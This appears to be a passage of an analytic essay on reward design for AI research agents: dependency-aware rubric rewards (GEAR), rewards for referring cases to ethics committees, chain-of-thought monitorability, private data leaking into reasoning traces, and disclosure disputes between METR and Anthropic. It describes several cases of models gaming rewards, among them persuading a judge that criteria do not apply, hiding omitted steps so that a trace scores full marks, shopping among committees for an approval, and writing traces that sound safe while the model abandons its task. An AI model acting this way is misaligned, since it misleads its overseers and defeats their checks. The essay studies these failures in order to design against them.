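Plan C should get credit for sharing its work only if there is work to share. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, developed GEAR, a reward method that accounts for such prerequisites. It uses a graph of which criteria depend on which others, built from the question and its rubric before training. If a prerequisite fails, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit when the link is weak and 20% when it is strong. Under a third kind of link, called activation, a criterion applies only if its condition holds and otherwise gets no credit.

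The judge's verdicts are uncertain, so GEAR treats them as probabilities. For a criterion with one prerequisite, it calculates

q = p × [r + (1 − r)λ]

Here p is the judge's probability that the plan meets the criterion, r is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit kept if it doesn't. With several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies p by one such bracket for each. The reward is an ordinary weighted sum that uses q in place of the verdict.

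Suppose the judge is 90% sure that Plan C protects privacy but only 10% sure that it contains an analysis. With a strong link between the two, q is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, so Plan C gets about 1.3 of the 5 privacy points instead of 4.5.

Lv and colleagues trained two small language models with GRPO and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

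| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates (no credit if a prerequisite fails) | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria, the closest test of specification, achieved a little over half of GEAR's improvement. Hard gates did worse than ignoring the conditions, probably because they discarded too much credit. In 300 cases labelled by people, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. When Lv and colleagues linked the criteria at random, the medical score was slightly lower than under the plain weighted sum, so the gains depend on having the right links. Two annotators judged 92% of a sample of links valid but did not measure how many links were missing.

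These tasks did not involve conflicts between research norms, and GEAR does not handle criteria that are alternatives to one another, such as the three sharing criteria. A developer could work around this by adding zero-weight criteria that check the relevant facts, such as whether the study uses participants' data, and activating each sharing criterion only when those facts make it applicable.

Soft conditions are dangerous for penalties because GEAR reduces those too. Suppose publishing records carries a 5-point penalty only if they describe patients. If a plan's vague wording leaves the judge just 30% sure that they do, the penalty falls to 1.5 points. A critical criterion should therefore not depend on a condition that the model can obscure.

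### Who decides which condition applies

A model in training can also raise its reward by changing which criteria apply. Some rubrics remove inapplicable criteria from both the points earned and the total available. If the judge were persuaded that the original reproducibility criterion didn't apply to Plan B, the plan's score would rise from 14/20 to 14/17, or from 0.70 to 0.82. Describing the data as "sensitive" might be enough to persuade the judge, even if the data were only rainfall measurements.

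The third sharing criterion creates a similar incentive. Arranging managed access takes more work than claiming that it is impossible, so if both earn 3 points, the model will tend to learn to make the claim. The developer could give only 2 points for the third criterion. This would not distort training when managed access is impossible for every plan in a group, because all of them lose the same point and GRPO subtracts the group's average. If the model can choose between datasets, it would have a small incentive to choose one that others can use.

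As with hazardous results, someone other than the model should set the label. For hospital records, the hospital's data custodian could label each dataset before training and record whether managed access is available. The judge would then look up the custodian's entry and ignore the plan's description of the data. The same conditions would apply to every plan that uses a given dataset, so no plan could score higher by describing the data differently.

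The system should treat new data as restricted until a person has labelled them, and it should get no credit in the meantime for being excused from sharing. Custodians also have an incentive to restrict data, since they may be blamed for a leak but seldom for excessive caution. They should therefore give reasons for restrictive labels, and someone else should check a sample.

### Rewarding a system for stopping to ask

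Furlan argues that no finite set of rules can cover every case, because the facts that matter morally can combine in endless ways. Human researchers take difficult cases to an ethics committee. Under the Common Rule, a US committee can approve a study, require changes to it or refuse it, and must explain a refusal in writing.

Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026, *From Overload to Insights*) designed an AI agent to help scientists analyse data from European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. They require the agent to request human approval for sensitive actions.

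An ordinary rubric discourages referral because a question to a committee meets few of the criteria for a good plan. The obvious remedy is to give each referral a fixed reward f. Suppose an acceptable plan scores 0.70, a plan with a violation scores 0, and the model's plan is acceptable with probability p. Going ahead with the plan then scores 0.70p on average, so referral scores higher whenever p is below f/0.70.

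| Reward for referral | When referral earns more than going ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.07 | The plan is less than 10% likely to be acceptable |
| 0.35 | The plan is less than 50% likely to be acceptable |
| 0.63 | The plan is less than 90% likely to be acceptable |
| Above 0.70 | Always |

No fixed referral reward suits every task, because some tasks are harder than others. With a reward of 0.35, the model would refer every task on which its best plan scores 0.30, even a harmless study of rainfall. On a task where an acceptable plan scores 0.95, it would go ahead despite a 60% chance of a violation.

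It would be better to make the reward depend on the reviewer's decision. Suppose an approved plan keeps its score s minus a small fee c for the reviewer's time, and a refused plan just pays the fee. A violation that the model did not refer gets a penalty L. If the reviewer is always right, the average rewards are

going ahead: ps − (1 − p)L

referring: ps − c

Referral is better when the chance of a violation, 1 − p, is greater than c/L, whatever the plan's score. With a fee c of 0.05 and a penalty L of 1, the model should refer any plan with more than a 5% chance of a violation. For a hazard with a penalty of 10, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

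The reward also has to distinguish real referrals from boilerplate, such as writing "We will consult an ethics committee" and then carrying on working. The judge should check the record of the system's actions to confirm that it stopped working, and check that the referral names the conflicting norms and describes the best plan for each.

Reviewers' time is the main practical limit. Sampling eight plans for each of Goel and colleagues' 6,872 machine-learning goals would produce about 55,000 plans. If the model referred a tenth of them and each review took 45 minutes, one pass through the data would require more than 4,000 hours of review. A developer would probably have to train mainly on cases that committees had already decided, and have people review new ones. Staff at European XFEL similarly worried that an AI agent could increase the demand for human support if users began reporting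 problems with its code.

### How consistent reviewers are

Committees sometimes treat the same study differently. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Most of this disagreement was about procedure, and a single low-risk study can't show how often committees disagree about difficult ones. The conference reviews that Nishi and colleagues studied are less reassuring, because usually only one of several reviewers raised the ethical concern.

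Inconsistent review changes when a model learns to refer a plan. If reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of acceptable plans, a model whose acceptable plans score 0.70 does better to go ahead without referral until the chance of a violation reaches about 11%, instead of 5%. A model can also exploit wrong approvals by trying several committees. If each committee has an independent 10% chance of approving a bad plan, a model that can try five has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. The system should therefore be required to send each case to an assigned committee and disclose any earlier refusals.

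AI tools could take over some of the preparation. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype for researchers in the social sciences and humanities, who often lack access to a suitable committee. A researcher submits a proposal, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds. The report covers essential principles, such as informed consent and confidentiality, which every proposal must meet, and contextual ones, such as cultural sensitivity, which apply only where relevant. It gives a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements.

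Grohmann does not want EthicAlly to replace committees. A language model can assess the same proposal differently on different runs, and the assistant that NeurIPS tested on authors' checklists was inconsistent in this way. A model trained on a committee's past decisions could also copy that committee's biases. Human reviewers may think less carefully if they believe that an AI system has already done the work.

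For an AI research system, such a tool could point out missing information in a referral before a person reads it. Using the tool's risk score to decide which plans people see would be riskier, because the model could learn to describe a hazardous study in words that score low, and no person would then review it.

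## Transparent reasoning against containment of hazardous information

A process reward can score only what the judge can read. If the reward covers how an AI system chose its method, the judge needs the reasoning trace, the written record of how the system reached its plan or result. A developer who wants to reward good research conduct therefore has a reason to reward complete traces.

But a complete trace of sensitive work contains sensitive information. In the hospital study, the model may copy a patient's record into its trace while deciding whom to include. In a study of a dangerous virus, it may work out a hazardous method step by step, even if the final plan leaves it out.

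### Who reads a trace, and where the copies go

A trace has several possible readers, who need it for different purposes.

| Reader | Purpose | Would a partial version be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Deciding whether the work meets each criterion | Not for criteria about the reasoning itself |
| Developer | Finding faults in the model, judge or rubric | Usually, if the full trace is available for suspicious cases |
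| Outside evaluator | Checking the developer's claims | No, because the developer would choose what to leave out |
| User | Understanding a particular plan | Usually |
| Public | Holding the developer to account | Perhaps, if someone independent has seen the rest |

A developer can let the judge read a trace while hiding it from the public. Much of the apparent conflict between transparency and containment comes from criteria that require a "transparent" trace without saying who should be able to read it. A real conflict remains if the judge runs on servers that the developer can't secure, or if the public has good reason to distrust everyone who has seen the full trace.

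Even a trace meant only for the judge spreads during training. The training program usually logs every attempt and copies the trace into the judge's prompt. If the model makes eight attempts at a task and the judge votes five times on each, the program creates eight logged traces and 40 judge prompts. If the judge runs on another company's servers, copies may remain there too. Developers also read samples to look for faults, and may later train a new model or a better judge on high-scoring traces.

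The model in training can also learn the hazardous information. GRPO makes every part of a high-scoring attempt more likely, including any dangerous detail in the trace. Deleting the files afterwards doesn't undo this. A developer can exclude hazardous passages from the update, but only after someone has found them.

### When leaving out a step earns full marks

A rubric for the virus study might have two criteria of equal weight, "explains every design step" and "contains no hazardous detail". If the study has ten steps and the sixth is hazardous, the model can write out all ten, replace the sixth with a note that it is withholding a step, or drop the sixth and reword the steps around it to hide the gap.

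| Trace | Explains every step | No hazardous detail | Weighted sum | With a veto on hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps | met | unmet | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note in place of the sixth step | unmet | met | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden gap, which the judge misses | met | met | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hidden gap, which the judge notices | unmet | met | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hiding the gap never scores lower than admitting it. Even if the judge notices 90% of hidden gaps, hiding one earns 0.55 on average. Hiding a gap makes the model appear to meet every criterion, whereas boilerplate lets a plan make up for a criterion it fails.

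A model might leave out a step in its reasoning because the step would help an attacker, or because it would reveal that the model had invented its data. If the remaining text is the same in both cases, a judge that reads only that text can't tell which reason applied, however the developer words the rubric. The judge needs other evidence, such as the full trace or the record of the system's actions.

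A reasoning trace can also sound responsible when the model has not done its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks in which language models had to stay faithful to a source document. On sources that the models tended to resist, an older Claude model argued in 65% of its traces that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. Someone who read only the trace would find careful reasoning about safety and might not realise that the model had abandoned its task.

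The developer can remove the incentive by changing the first criterion. An admitted gap could count as an explanation if the model puts the missing step in a sealed file that a vetted reviewer can open. Admitting the gap would then score 1.0, while hiding it would still average 0.55. The reviewer has to open at least a sample of the files, or the model could submit empty ones.

### What a trace can prove

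The main argument for keeping full traces comes from AI safety research, where a trace is usually called a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading traces can reveal misbehaviour because some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing. A transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading language models, can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each piece of text, so for longer reasoning it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, and some that exploited flaws in their rewards have written phrases such as "Let's hack".

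Neither fact guarantees a complete record of a model's reasoning. A model can do short reasoning without writing it down, and the harmful part may be short. Korbak and colleagues therefore don't treat a harmless-looking trace as strong evidence of safety and recommend monitoring traces only alongside other methods.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding features of the trace directly may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. Penalising a model for what it writes in its trace can teach it to leave that content out without changing its behaviour, according to research summarised in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). Korbak and colleagues still don't rule out scoring the trace, because this could also teach models to reason more safely.

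Newer work measures how much readers can learn from a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate a trace's legibility (how easily a person can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the output it contains). "Explains every design step" is essentially a coverage criterion.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, combined these two ratings into one score from 0 to 4. Training a model to write shorter traces lowered its score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained it further with a reward for how much each trace revealed about the output that followed it:

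reward = [log P(output | its own trace) − log (average of P(output | trace) over the group)] / length of output

The group consisted of the model's traces for the same question, including the one that led to the output. The reward was high when the output was much more likely after its own trace than after the others. A second term discouraged the model from changing what its traces meant, for example by inventing a private code. This training recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

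A developer can therefore partly repair uninformative traces. But this reward depends only on what the trace reveals about the output. If the model omits a hazardous step from both the trace and the output, the reward gives it little incentive to restore the step to the trace.

A complete trace also helps only if the judge can use it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested a jury of three OpenAI models on 59 analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It chose the right label 42% of the time, whereas labelling everything "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. It recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses from three different models.

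The task was difficult but feasible. Two people who labelled the analyses agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.56, while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of how a program would overflow its memory, although the explanation was technically wrong according to both human reviews.

The jury's failure doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresented how the model reached its answers. Li and colleagues found some evidence that they were partly faithful. Suppressing an internal signal linked to spotting a vulnerability changed 15 of the 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11.

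In their other experiment, some questions included a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did too, so the experiment doesn't show that the trace helped.

A developer should therefore check whether sensitive traces improve the judge's verdicts before circulating them. If the judge does equally well with only the plan and the record of actions, it doesn't need the traces.

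### Private records in traces

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models acting as personal assistants included private data in their reasoning traces. They used 20 invented user profiles, each with 26 facts such as age and health conditions, and told the models to replace private facts in their traces with placeholders. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and the eighth did so in 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one private fact.

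In about three-quarters of the leaks that Green and colleagues examined, the model simply restated the fact it was considering, as in "The user's age is 34." Models also continued their reasoning inside the answer about 5.6% of the time on average, which could expose private facts to anyone who read the answer.

When Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of answers without a leak rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data also rose, by about 12 points. A reward that scores only the final plan could therefore increase even as more of the logged traces contain patients' details.

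*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends these tests to confidential records about other people, which is closer to the hospital study. In four families of models, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the trace. One model, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, rarely leaked records in its answers but exposed them in half of its replies when the trace was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter searching for the original wording could miss the leak.

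Developers can also train models in contextual integrity, the idea that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits the situation. For example, a patient's medication history may go to a doctor but not to a travel website. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a prompt for making a model reason about contextual integrity before it acts. Reinforcement learning on a synthetic dataset then strengthens this reasoning.

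This should help an AI system decide which facts belong in a research plan. But the model has to think about the private facts to decide, and the results in *Leaky Thoughts* suggest that it will often write them down in its reasoning. If the reward covers only the plan, nothing discourages this. The developer also has to treat the judge and the log as recipients of these facts, since a hospital might let a judge on its own servers read a record but not let the developer store it.

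### Five ways to limit the spread

| Remedy | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A cleared judge in a closed environment | The secret and the judge's full evidence | Money, time and checking by outsiders |
| Redaction after scoring | The judge's evidence, and most of the secret in stored copies | Later reviewers' ability to recheck the score |
| A summary in place of the trace | Most of the secret | Signs of doubt or error that the judge may need |
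| A structured statement that a check took place | Nearly all of the secret | The reasoning behind the check |
| Leaving the trace unscored | The trace's value as evidence | Any direct reward for good reasoning |

The judge could read the full trace inside a closed environment, like those for health records and for data at the higher Biosecurity Data Levels, and release only its verdicts. Ten yes-or-no verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations, far too few to convey a laboratory method. Written feedback could convey a method, so someone would have to check it before release.

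The people who audit the judge would need clearance too. To protect companies' secrets, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model generate or see its outputs (METR, 2026). Staff refer to such models by codenames and keep a log of slips and near misses. These rules address careless conversation, which a secure server can't prevent.

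Redacting a reasoning trace before the model answers can change the answer. When Green and colleagues replaced private facts in the trace at that stage, the share of answers without leaks rose by about 3 points on average, but the models shared 8 points fewer of the facts they should have shared. Redacting after scoring changes neither the answer nor the score, but it depends on a good filter. If a trace mentions a hazardous detail ten times and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each mention, there is a 40% chance that at least one remains.

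A summary can mislead the judge. Li and colleagues point out that it may omit hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. In the virus study, the summary would also leave out the sixth step, so the judge still couldn't tell caution from concealment. A separate model should write the summary from the full trace, because otherwise the model in training would learn to write whatever summary scores best.

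A structured statement might record that someone checked the planned data against an official list, along with the level that applied and the controls that followed. If the model being trained fills in the statement, it becomes another criterion the model can meet with boilerplate. The statement becomes useful when a separate program runs the check and records the result where the model can't change it.

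If the trace is unscored, training does not directly reward the model for making it look good. The judge scores the plan, the code and the record of actions, and an investigator opens the trace only when something seems wrong. A developer who keeps changing the training in response to what investigators find may still select for models whose traces reveal less. The trace also needs secure storage, because leaving it unscored does not contain any hazardous information in it.

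For most research norms, the best default seems to be storing the reasoning trace securely and not scoring it. Without reading the trace, the judge can still check where the records went, who can use them and whom the study included. Using a judge cleared to read the trace is justified when the method is hazardous and a gap in the explanation could hide misconduct.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

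Many commercial models don't show users their raw traces, and some providers offer summaries instead. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, don't recommend for or against showing the raw traces. If users could see them, they could report problems. But companies would then be under pressure to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity by training the traces to look safe, which might make the traces less useful for monitoring.

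Developers have been more willing to show traces to outside evaluators. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

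The weakness of this approach became clear in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Most of the disputed evidence concerned company data rather than reasoning traces, but the conflict between checking and containment was the same.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

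METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The hidden evidence included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, as they would if a reasoning trace included a note that a step had been withheld. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

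Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing techniques that speed it up could increase the danger. The UK House of Commons committee on business and technology asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused and added that the information was "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

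The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case against publication doesn't rule out showing the report to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December. He also argued that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

In September, before METR's report, Ajeya Cotra made a broader case for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that others can't examine. METR's report supports her point. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

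METR still criticised Anthropic, even though the company had the right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

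Anthropic's argument is good against full publication but much weaker against showing the evidence to a few more readers in confidence. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which Anthropic could reduce by having them read the report on its premises. Outsiders also can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's business. A second cleared reader could check each redaction against the reason given for it, provided that someone other than Anthropic chose the reader. Someone other than the developer should also choose who opens a model's sealed files, since a developer that wants high scores may prefer a reviewer who seldom looks inside.
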